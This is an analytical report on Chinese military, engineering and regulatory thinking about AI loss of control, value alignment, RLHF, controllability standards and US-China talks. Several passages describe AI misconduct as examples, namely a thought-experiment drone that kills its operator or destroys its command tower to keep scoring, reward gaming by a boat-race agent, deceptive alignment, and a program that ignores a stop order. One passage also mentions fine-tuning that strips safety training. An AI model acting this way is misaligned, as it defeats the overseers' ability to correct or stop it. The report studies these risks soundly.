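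Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 20 targets worth 10 points each and the operator forbids five. A drone that obeys scores 150, while one that kills the operator scores 200. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 100, but a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 200. Adding penalties one at a time only helps if the designers think of every way the drone could silence the operator.

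No such test took place. Hamilton told the organisers, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports the Air Force's denial, and TWZ changed the headline of its article, *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and he may well be right, but his story is not evidence that any weapon has behaved this way.

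The correction reached Chinese-language readers unevenly. On 2 June 2023, Taiwan's Central News Agency followed the Guardian in reporting the simulation as real (*美空軍模擬AI操控無人機 為完成任務竟殺死操作員*). The Society published its correction the same day. On Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, a contributor answered a similar news report by quoting the correction in Chinese and English. Both sources are Taiwanese, so they don't show how mainland defence journals treated the story. Bresnick's articles don't either, because they end in 2022.

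### A general writes about AGI

The clearest military discussion of machines beyond human control appeared in the newspaper PLA Daily, just after the period this report covers. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) asked whether people could supervise a machine more capable than themselves. Both worked at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, a former major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. They cited the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one.

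Rong and Hu also argued that AGI loses much of its power to deter if commanders don't let it fire weapons, but that letting it do so means machines decide who dies. They wrote that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values, yet their closing advice was to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

One of Rong and Hu's cases is wargame research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", which they wrongly credit to Cornell University. The researchers were mostly at Stanford, with others at Georgia Tech and Northeastern. The mistake probably arose because Cornell ran the website that hosted an early version of the study. Rong and Hu also don't mention that nuclear attacks were rare in the study. According to their English translator, later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as buying and deploying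 AI, and no visible debate followed the article.

### Accidents, the Party or the Americans

Fear of accidents is the simplest explanation for this concern, and it fits the technical articles well. Authors who complain to Chinese colleagues about paper records and missing test standards have little to gain by inventing the problem. Many of them seem as worried about the weapons failing to work as about losing control of them.

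Another possibility is that the Communist Party, to which the PLA belongs, wants no rival source of decisions. If so, one would expect authors to say that machines must obey the Party. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily for this kind of language and found that arguments about commanders and battlefields outnumbered those about Party control by more than 20 to one. Articles that gave commanders the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but most of that increase reflects growing coverage, because articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled.

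This counts against the Party explanation, but not decisively, because Lim used keywords rather than interpreting each article, and PLA Daily prints nothing without official approval. As Lim points out, an officer can also use professional language to defend the officer corps against politicians, not just algorithms. Officers have reason to feel insecure, since by January 2026 Xi's purges had left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled, and some American analysts think China's leaders want AI to make up for commanders they don't trust. An older influence is the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, more than weapons, decide wars. CNA found that many authors drew on this teaching, and an author can repeat it without thinking about either accidents or Party discipline.

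Keeping a commander in charge may not achieve much if the commander is badly informed. Lim found PLA Daily articles on faulty training data and others on falsified reports, but none that connected the purges with officers feeding false reports to AI. In 2026, PLA Daily warned that AI models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy*. Such a model would make a commander's decisions worse even if the commander kept the authority to make them.

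The study of American weaknesses explains more of the doubts in Bresnick's survey than the summary suggests. For seven of the 20 entries in the table on trust, Bresnick cites at least one article that, judging by its title, is about American or Russian forces. For five of those seven, Bresnick cites the same article, by Zeng Zilin, on the US military's difficulties with AI. The one author Bresnick cites as explicitly urging caution was writing about the American "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Some of the doubts in the survey may therefore be American doubts that Chinese authors read about and passed on.

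Research on a rival's military AI can also reflect concern about accidents. In 国防科技, 杨筱, 梁江海 and colleagues (2024) reviewed American strategy, spending and research and concluded that the United States still led in top-level and original work. Another 2024 study, *美国军事人工智能战略的调整*, offered its analysis of the Pentagon as a reference for China's military build-up and AI safety governance. An engineer who reads about an opaque American targeting system learns where it might fail and what to avoid in China's own systems.

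The explanations differ most clearly in where authors place the blame. Authors worried about accidents point to Chinese data, sensors and tests. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, blame American AI weapons for raising the risk of nuclear war, and advise China to strengthen its own AI forces while promoting global rules. In March 2026 China's defence ministry likewise used 失控 ("loss of control") against the United States, when its spokesman answered a question about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran (*人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, 2026). On this evidence, engineers worried mainly about unreliable machines, while strategists and officials worried at least as much about the United States having AI weapons.

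### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments have agreed on one narrow point, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

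The Lima statement set a limit that both leaders could accept, which the Geneva talks had struggled to do for non-nuclear weapons. It did not set up inspections, and neither side gave up any weapons. Five months earlier, Bresnick had suggested talks on limiting AI in nuclear command.

The statement covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it, so a leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles would still be making a human decision. Authors in Bresnick's survey had warned about opaque algorithms in early-warning systems as well as in nuclear command.

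## How "value alignment" entered Chinese journals after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two years, authors in Chinese journals on cars, medicine, telecommunications, teaching and news were writing about 对齐 (duiqi, "alignment") or 价值对齐 (jiazhi duiqi, "value alignment"). The 2021 Peking University article had followed Bostrom in asking how to load values into a machine far more intelligent than people. Most of the later authors were working with an existing chatbot and wanted it to give suitable answers.

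Baidu's tutorial for programmers, *PaddleNLP 大模型新手指南-对齐*, defines alignment as making a language model behave in line with human expectations or values, so that it says the right thing. The two can conflict, as when a user expects help with a fraud, so developers still have to decide which comes first.

### How rankings train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't teach it which of two fluent answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, teaches it this in three steps.

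Developers first train the model on good example answers. The model then writes several answers to the same question, people rank them, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers the way those people would. Its scores usually follow the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 90 percent of annotators prefer A, its score should be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

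In the last step, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training program adjusts the language model to

maximise E[r] − β × KL(new model, old model)

Here E[r] is the average score, KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model might find strange text that scores well but reads badly, much as OpenAI's boat found the lagoon. With β = 1, an ideal training run multiplies the odds of A over B by nine. A model that used to write B twice as often as A would then write A 4.5 times as often as B.

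The calculation is the same whatever reason people had for preferring A. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet that calls neighbours to a protest at a chemical plant and includes the manager's home address. The model produces three answers: a leaflet with the address, a leaflet without it, and a refusal that recommends the local complaints office. How the annotators rank them depends on what the developer has told them to reward.

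| Annotators reward | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the user asked | Leaflet with address | Leaflet without address | Refusal |
| Avoiding harm to others | Leaflet without address | Refusal | Leaflet with address |
| Protecting "social stability" | Refusal | Leaflet without address | Leaflet with address |

Each row would produce a different chatbot from the same program, and its developer could call any of them aligned.

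### Content rules as alignment

Chinese law influenced those instructions from the start. In July 2023 seven government departments issued interim measures on generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which took effect that August. Among other requirements, companies that offer such services to the public must uphold "core socialist values", keep their models from producing content that incites subversion, take steps against discrimination, and respect privacy.

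The measures don't use the word 对齐, but two of their provisions apply directly to the method. Companies must write clear rules for labeling training data and train the people who label it. When a company finds illegal output, it must correct the problem, for example by training the model further.

The 90 percent pass mark in the 2025 content standard dates from an October 2023 draft, which applied it to 1,000 test questions, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. The final version requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which companies update every month. China Media Project found a set of sample questions that a body involved in the drafting had helped to write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as a matter of "undermining national unity". When the project asked about Taiwan's democratisation,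 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu answered that there was no such thing.

That answer doesn't prove that Zhipu used RLHF to produce it. In *Large Model Safety and Practice from Multiple Perspectives* (2024), Wang Xiaochen, Zhang Kun and Zhang Peng, all of Zhipu, describe value alignment as one of three parts of a company's safety work, alongside test sets and a safety system for the online service. Such systems commonly screen questions and answers outside the model, so they can block a reply that the model would have given.

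Some scholars outside computing also measured alignment in political terms. Hu Zhengrong and Yan Jiaqi (2024), in the journalism journal 新闻大学, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's Ernie Bot write 720 comments on 120 international news stories, using prompts that specified different values. They introduce value alignment as a question of human society's survival, but they tested it by comparing news comments. By default, Ernie Bot came closer to the values China officially promotes, but GPT-4 Turbo was better at adopting values on request. The second result measures obedience to the user, since a model that will argue for any values on request isn't committed to particular ones.

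Liu Jiani and Wang Yuehe (2024), in *总体国家安全观视域下大语言模型的语言安全风险逻辑*, warned that foreign builders could use training data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) to give a model an ideology that slowly erodes a country's own values. They saw alignment by foreign builders as a threat to 安全 (anquan), which here clearly means security.

### Alignment as fitting a model to a job

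Vehicle engineers used "alignment" in a different sense. Tang Xiaolin, Gan Lu and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred works in *Large Model Alignment Technology for Autonomous Driving* (2024), published in *Automotive Engineering*. They define alignment technology as the link between a general model and self-driving, which engineers make by fine-tuning the model or writing better prompts. This definition includes training a vision model to find lanes and adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model so that it can recognise objects in laser scans.

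In their review, Tang and colleagues describe RLHF and cite OpenAI's work on it, as well as studies that try to match a car's driving style to people's or adapt it to passengers' wishes. But they treat these uses of human preferences as a few more ways to make a model useful in a car. They propose work on automated alignment, better data, smaller models that fit a car's computer, and fairness, since a system that recognises cyclists less reliably than cars puts cyclists at risk. They also complain that most of the research stopped at simulation and paid too little attention to safety, law and ethics.

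The content rules hardly matter here, because the 2023 measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, and a program that plans lane changes is unlikely to produce content that undermines national unity.

In medicine, the definition sounds closer to the usual one. Chen Xiaohong, Liu Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Technology and Application Development of Medical Foundation Model*, write that a model's output must agree with the norms and values of the medical profession. They recommend writing prompts that draw on medical knowledge and fine-tuning the model on medical tasks with correct answers attached. They do not include RLHF, perhaps because few medical developers were using it. *ChiMed-GPT* (2024), a paper at a language-technology conference, presented a Chinese medical model trained with RLHF and observed that most such models had only been fine-tuned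 on correct answers.

Chen and colleagues' paper appeared in 中国工程科学, which had published the 2021 article on superintelligence, and the Academy of Engineering again helped fund the work. They don't cite the earlier article, though they cite foreign medical AI research, including work from Google on testing models' clinical knowledge. In the passage on alignment, they cite only two Chinese industry reports. If the idea came from abroad, they seem to have received it second-hand.

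They come closer to the question of control when they discuss responsibility and ask whether a medical model should be autonomous, semi-autonomous or entirely subordinate. They call for rules on accountability, ethical review and risk-based regulation. They do not connect any of this to alignment, although a doctor's power to overrule a model matters most when its alignment has failed.

Doctors and patients may also disagree about whose values count. In medical ethics, Chen Antian, Lu Jun and Zhang Xinqing (2024) start from World Health Organization guidance on large models in *生成式人工智能对医患共享决策的影响机制探究* and want AI to serve patients' own preferences. Two people with the same cancer can reasonably choose different treatments, so a model that always recommends the standard one could fail one of them. In education, Zhang Wei (2024) recommends in *智慧教育赋能教育强国研究* that researchers study how to align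 models with "educational values", a phrase that could cover both patience with slow learners and patriotic teaching.

Unlike some other industry authors, engineers at the equipment maker ZTE used "alignment" much as AI researchers do. In *大语言模型对齐研究综述*, published in *Telecommunications Science*, Liu Kunlin, Qu Xinji and colleagues (2024) surveyed ways to keep models from giving false or harmful answers, along with the collections of human preferences that developers train on. *基于大语言模型的电力系统通用人工智能展望* (2024), a review of general AI for power systems, named data quality, interpretability and privacy as the challenges and did not list alignment among them. Grid engineers such as Du and colleagues took up the word later.

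### The 2023 letters and deceptive alignment

Two foreign appeals had made loss of control front-page news in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Huang Tiejun signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

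Neither the car article nor the medical article mentions either appeal. The omission means little in the car article, because an engineer adapting a model to detect lanes has no particular reason to cite a letter about GPT-4's successors. There was more reason to cite the appeals in the medical article, which discusses dangers at length, from poisoned training data to the shock of learning from a chatbot that one has a fatal disease.

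The car engineers did adopt the term "deceptive alignment", but with almost the opposite meaning. AI safety researchers use it for something close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping a different goal. Tang and colleagues call for research on 欺骗性对齐, the literal translation, but say that it is also known as "hallucination alignment" and aims to solve problems such as biased data and out-of-date information. They give no source for the term, so they may have taken it from someone else's list of open problems.

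Something similar happened with oversight. People can rank answers only if they can tell which is better, and this gets harder as models become more capable than the people who check them. Tang and colleagues describe a method in which another AI system does the ranking. Alignment researchers study such methods partly because they hope to supervise systems that people can't supervise alone, and they worry that the AI judge may have its own faults. Tang and colleagues recommend the method because it costs less than paying people to rank answers.

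Philosophers kept more of the original concern than engineers did, but proposed much less that anyone could build. In *人工智能伦理治理范式*, submitted in March 2024, Xia Yonghong (2025) argued that programmers can't fully capture human values, and that machines that formed their own might turn out hostile and endanger human survival. Xia proposed a "symbiosis" of human and machine values instead. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, described a "reverse alignment" that begins with deception about values and ends with AI shaping people's values. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) warned that treating alignment as a matter of technical control might bring the "singularity" closer.

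### What Chinese AI researchers covered

By the autumn of 2023, the missing material was available to Chinese AI researchers. That October, a large group including Gao Wen, the last author of the 2021 article, released *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which made controllability one of its four aims for an aligned system. Concordia AI reported that the survey divided the field into "forward" alignment, or training systems well, and "backward" alignment, or checking and governing them afterwards. Most of the alignment in the car and medical articles is forward alignment.

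A team at Tianjin University published another survey, this one on language models. It separated "outer" alignment, giving a model the right goal, from "inner" alignment, making sure the model has learned that goal. It also covered how people might oversee systems they can't easily check. The team's companion survey on testing covered power-seeking and self-awareness. Researchers at Fudan University wrote that AI agents that surpassed people and developed ambitions might "attempt to seize control of the world".

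The difference between AI researchers and everybody else is easy to exaggerate, however. In May 2024 the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* published a special issue on the safety of large models. Its editors' introduction, *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), mentions the May 2023 extinction statement but not the March 2023 letter, and translates "extinction" as the milder 毁灭性 ("devastating"). The editors also mention Hinton's doubt about controlling a more intelligent species, and OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for "superalignment", the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in the same month the special issue was published.

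They also discuss goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but then pursues the wrong thing elsewhere. But they say the risks of large models are mainly harmful and untrue output, and most of the 12 articles they chose deal with those risks. The subjects include offensive memes, fake news and tricks for getting past a chatbot's refusals. Judging by the editors' descriptions, none of the articles is about supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

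### Whether "AI safety" in China means content control

China Media Project argued that political control comes first in Chinese AI safety, partly in response to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The project points out that companies can't legally launch a public chatbot in China until they have filed it with the internet regulator and met the regulator's standards. There was no comparable test for deception or power-seeking in 2023 or 2024.

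Others think foreigners underrate Chinese work on the larger risks. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI made this case in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast interview. They aren't disinterested, since their organisation exists to promote AI safety in China and both co-wrote the October 2023 survey, but much of their evidence is public and easy to check.

Some of this work is technical. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan and the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor were enough to remove the safety training from openly available models, including Chinese ones. The finding shows how shallow alignment training can be, and it probably applies to political rules as much as to rules about weapons.

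Official rules also covered more than content. In October 2023 ten government departments issued a plan for ethical review of research, which required outside experts to review certain AI projects before development. These included algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health. The post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* adds that most domestic AI safety standards at the time were about security and robustness, and that the main standards body had mentioned alignment in a 2023 document.

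China Media Project is therefore right about what the regulator enforced on chatbots, but that is a poor guide to what Chinese researchers and car engineers were studying. When the car engineers wrote about "alignment", they mostly did not mean political content or catastrophe.

Concordia AI suggested that regulators could later use the methods in the draft content standard for more serious risks. This seems optimistic. A pass mark of 90 percent on 1,000 questions allows 100 bad answers, which may be tolerable for rude remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen. Also, if a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 would miss it about nine times out of ten (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

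Officials moved slowly towards addressing the larger risks in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that plans for future technical standards included frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models. It also covered new Chinese papers on superalignment. That spring the government spoke for the first time of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. But *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the final version of the first national standards on generative AI still dealt with current harms. The same issue covered Chinese papers on deception by AI.

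In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices for leading models had risen severalfold. By September, according to its *AI Safety in China*, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, and a third version of the national safety framework followed within weeks. Chinese research on value alignment in firms was still at an early stage, however, according to Wang Yanfei, Zhang Xiaonian and Zhu Yu (2026) in *企业人工智能价值对齐*, a management review published in August.

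## Controllability in international standards and Chinese governance documents

By 2024 Chinese authors were using 可控 (kekong, "controllable") for chips, wind farms, weapons and chatbots, but few defined it. Two standards committees, whose job includes settling such questions, took up the subject that year. In April ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a 34-page technical specification numbered TS 8200. In September TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI safety framework that discusses AI escaping human control.

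ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, so TS 8200 ranks below a full international standard. Its use is voluntary.

### What a controllable system must do

TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system", a definition taken from an earlier ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology. To be controllable, a system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. These two requirements resemble Kalman's observability and controllability, except that Kalman's are properties of equations and these are features an engineer has to build into a product.

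The controller can be an authorised human or "another external agent", and the definition deliberately leaves open who or what is in charge. One AI program could therefore control another, and the controlled system would meet the definition even if no human were watching. The document accurately describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but controllability doesn't ensure that oversight takes place.

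In TS 8200, a state is a stage of operation. The numbers inside an AI system change all the time, so engineers have to group them into a manageable set of states, such as "driving", "handing over" and "stopped". TS 8200 recommends that each state mean something for the system's job and last long enough to test. Qualified people should be able to observe it, for example through logs, and a defined set of operations should lead into it. This approach suits a lorry or a robot arm, but it is harder to apply to a language model because nobody yet knows how to reliably log a state such as "misleading the user".

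A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including any that engineers are uncertain about. The text doesn't define "loss of control", but it does define an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Possible reasons include lost communications, limited resources, security problems and "system defection", which presumably means a defect.

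This sense is much narrower than most Chinese uses of 失控 (shikong, "loss of control"). OpenAI's boat was never out of control in this sense, because the researchers could have ended the game at any time. The Uber test car wasn't either, because its operator could have braked. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment would be out of control once it had destroyed the tower that carried its orders.

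The word "cannot", however, leaves one case unclear. Suppose a program receives an order to stop, is able to stop, and carries on because stopping would lower its score. It isn't controllable, because it fails the requirement to accept and carry out instructions. But it doesn't clearly fit the definition of an out-of-control state either, because it could have executed the order. This case worried Bostrom most, and the listed reasons, which mostly describe breakdowns, don't obviously cover it.

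### A driver takes over from a lorry

People apply control at "control points", such as a switch, a software function or a part that receives signals. In a transfer of control, these points pass from one controller to another. The transfer doesn't require the new controller to use them, and the difference between having control and using it can matter a great deal when time is short.

Suppose a self-driving lorry is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) when it detects a barrier across its lane 250 metres ahead. It can't plan a way round, so it calls the driver. With brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared, it needs 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres to stop. The driver must therefore brake within

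(250 − 62.5) / 25 = 7.5 seconds

The driver, who has been reading, needs longer than that:

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry sounds an alarm and the driver notices | 1 | 1 |
| The driver takes the wheel and finds the brake | 2 | 3 |
| The driver works out what is happening | 4 | 7 |
| The driver decides to brake and does so | 1 | 8 |

The transfer of control is complete after three seconds, when the driver is holding the wheel and the brake. But by the eighth second the lorry has only 50 metres left, and it hits the barrier at about 40 kilometres an hour. A test that stopped timing at the transfer would have recorded 4.5 seconds to spare.

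Training might help the driver respond faster, but giving the driver more time is easier. If the lorry slows gently, by 1 metre per second squared, from the moment it detects the barrier, it covers 168 metres in those eight seconds and slows to 17 metres per second. It then needs 29 metres to stop and has 82 metres left.

When the lorry slows down, the vehicles behind have to brake too. The drafters include such effects in the "cost of control", along with the time, energy and materials that control uses, and they treat the cost of a transfer separately. They also warn that during a handover the lorry may be unable to detect whether the driver is awake, and the driver may not know whether the lorry is still steering.

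According to the introduction, a transfer should ideally stay within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". A single time limit would hardly suit every industry, since eight seconds is too slow for this lorry but ample for a system that sorts job applications. The chapter on testing covers verification and validation, with functional and non-functional tests of controllability, and two annexes show how to document the results. Systems that go on learning in use have separate requirements.

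The committee softened some of this. The original proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, stated that a transfer "should be easily executable" and that its effectiveness "needs to be tested". In the published introduction, effectiveness "can be tested". The committee broadened the wording on safety, however. The proposal referred to safety for "end-users", and ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a late draft, still had "for users" in the corresponding sentence. The final version has "users and other persons", which includes pedestrians.

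### Who proposed it

China may have been behind an international document on controllability. Chinese officials had been asking for "controllable" AI since 2017, and the records support this explanation but do not prove it.

AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) dates the project's first stage to August 2021. The Chinese white paper in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 edition)* (2021) lists 31 projects of SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, none about controllability. The white paper calls for more Chinese proposals and more Chinese experts in posts such as secretary and convener. It also includes controllability in a Chinese model for assessing AI risk. But it credits a 2020 SC 42 report with recommending controllability as a way to make AI more trustworthy, so the committee already had the idea.

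Better evidence comes from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* describes the Chinese group that manages the country's dealings with SC 42. Its list of ongoing work identifies only three international projects by number, including TS 8200. SC 42 had 23 projects in progress in 2021, so these three were probably ones that Chinese experts were leading or doing much of the drafting for. By July 2025 the group had led six published international standards, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), which doesn't name them.

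None of these records identifies the proposer or the editor. The late draft names the American standards institute, ANSI, but only as the secretariat, which handles administration for all of SC 42. Even a proposal form may not show which country led a project. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), for guidelines on the risks of generative AI, lists the subcommittee as proposer, although SESEC describes that project as led by China. China therefore probably led TS 8200, but this is unconfirmed. Even if China did lead it, the text would not be a statement of Chinese policy, because experts from other countries comment on such drafts and their national bodies vote on them.

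### Loss of control in China's framework

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 to put into effect the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. The committee listed loss of control over future AI among the ethical risks, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. It feared that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people.

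Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee kept the structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines, but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025) describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance throughout a system's life.

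The committee also added the possibility of a sudden, unexpected "leap" (跃迁) in intelligence, which resembles Bostrom's intelligence explosion. Loss of control had previously been an item in a list of dangers, but the committee now made preventing it part of one of the framework's principles, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Under this principle, developers and regulators should strictly prevent risks that threaten human survival.

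The description still mixes up self-awareness with escape from human control. Its heading puts the awakening of self-awareness first, much as the 2021 Peking University paper tied danger to consciousness. An engineer can check for self-replication, but not for self-awareness.

The measures are also much more detailed for bad content than for loss of control. "Guardrails" use rules and a second model to screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, which is supposed to ensure the 可控性 (kekongxing, "controllability") of the generated content. Here the word describes text, as it does in the content standard, which lists 31 risks. For loss of control, the committee asks for monitoring, emergency plans and regular tests by developers, but doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

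Companies do not have to comply with version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a useful guide to how Chinese policy experts think about risk, and possibly a preview of technical standards and regulations. Carnegie also reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* plausibly argues that yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence without passing new binding rules.

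### The two senses of 失控

Neither version formally defined loss of control. Li Qiang, who teaches military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, tried to do so for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, published on 28 December 2025. Li found no Chinese definition of the term for AI, so he started from the ordinary word and distinguished two senses: a thing failing to operate by its rules or as people wish, and people losing the ability to manage it.

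Li's proposed definition joins the two with "or". An AI system is out of control if it doesn't operate according to the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. Either is enough, and examples from engineering and defence show how far apart they are:

| | People can intervene | People can't intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The system does what people intended | A grid forecast that an operator checks | A protective relay that trips within milliseconds |
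| The system does something else | OpenAI's boat | Hamilton's imaginary drone |

Under Li's definition, the boat and the drone are both out of control. The relay may be too, depending on whether setting and testing it beforehand counts as effective supervision. TS 8200 would count only the drone as out of control, because the relay isn't in an unsafe state. Li's definition is therefore better at identifying bad goals but worse at distinguishing an emergency from an ordinary software bug.

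Li's examples give 失控 a further meaning. Version 2.0 applies the term to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which a chatbot might pass on to terrorists. The model may then be following its user's instructions perfectly while people lose control of the knowledge. Liu Yidong had already written about the loss of control over knowledge in 2002.

Li also suggests borrowing from international law, where courts ask whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group or "effective control" of a particular act. An AI system would take the place of the armed group. The comparison is risky because those tests help decide whether a state is responsible. If they applied to weapons, a government whose drone didn't follow commands could argue that it had lacked effective control and so wasn't to blame. If that argument succeeded, the law would reward armies for building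 drones they couldn't control.

The statement in the glossary's Chinese text that no definition exists (尚不存在) is too strong, since Wang Yanyu had published one in 2020. The English version, "no established definition", is more accurate. Five years after Wang's article, a specialist looking for definitions either didn't find Wang's or didn't think it had been widely adopted.

Authors had therefore been adding cases without shared criteria for which ones belonged. Wang could put a factory robot, a trading program and an airliner under one heading, and other authors had no agreed grounds for objecting.

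### Advice on agents and the talks in Shenzhen

By 2026 the practical question was how much to let AI agents do by themselves. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with other software, for example by searching a database or making a payment. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave advice on agents in an interview published in English by China Daily as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

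Wu worries that agents will exceed their authority, learn false information, conflict with one another or give hackers access to everything the agents can use. Wu recommends giving agents free access to simple information but strictly limiting their access to money and private data. A log should record their decisions, the tools they use and changes to their memory. Users should start agents on low-risk tasks and extend their powers as trust grows. Users can also have an agent propose a plan instead of acting on it, and make the final decision themselves.

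This is more practical than anything the academy's journal printed about superintelligence in 2021. The log serves the same purpose as observation in TS 8200, and approving a plan beforehand avoids the lorry driver's problem of having to take over in seconds. Extending trust gradually is the weak point, because an agent that handles restaurant bookings well may have had no opportunity to do harm. This is the problem behind Bostrom's treacherous turn. Wu doesn't discuss it, and presents agents mainly as useful assistants that make mistakes.

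Diplomats were using the same words. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. In its account of the talks, China called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

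China's wording, which calls for keeping AI always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下), had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Version 2.0 of the framework also uses it. The Chinese side therefore seems to have brought a domestic phrase to the talks. Its use there is good evidence of what China is willing to say, but weak evidence that the two presidents worked out a common position.

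### Words, definitions, tests and obligations

Some observers might call this norm-building. A norm is an expectation about how others will behave, strong enough that those who violate it face criticism or worse. Countries can begin to build one by using the same terms, then agree on what the terms mean, how to check whether they apply, and what each country must do. The documents differ considerably in how many of these steps they cover.

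| Document or statement | Words | Definitions | Tests | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 (2024) | Controllability, transfer of control | Agreed in an international committee | Methods for testing controllability | None, unless a law or contract requires its use |
| China's framework (2024, 2025) | Loss of control, human control | Describes the danger without defining it | Asks developers to test, with no common test | None |
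| Tsinghua glossary (2025) | Loss of control | One author's proposal | None | None |
| Wu's advice on agents (2026) | Human control | None | None | None |
| Biden–Xi statement in Lima (2024) | Human control | None | None | A political commitment on the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks (2026) | Human control | None | None | None in writing |

Governments share many terms, but using them commits a government to little. Each can promise human control and still keep its own view of whether a person must approve a strike, watch it or merely plan it.

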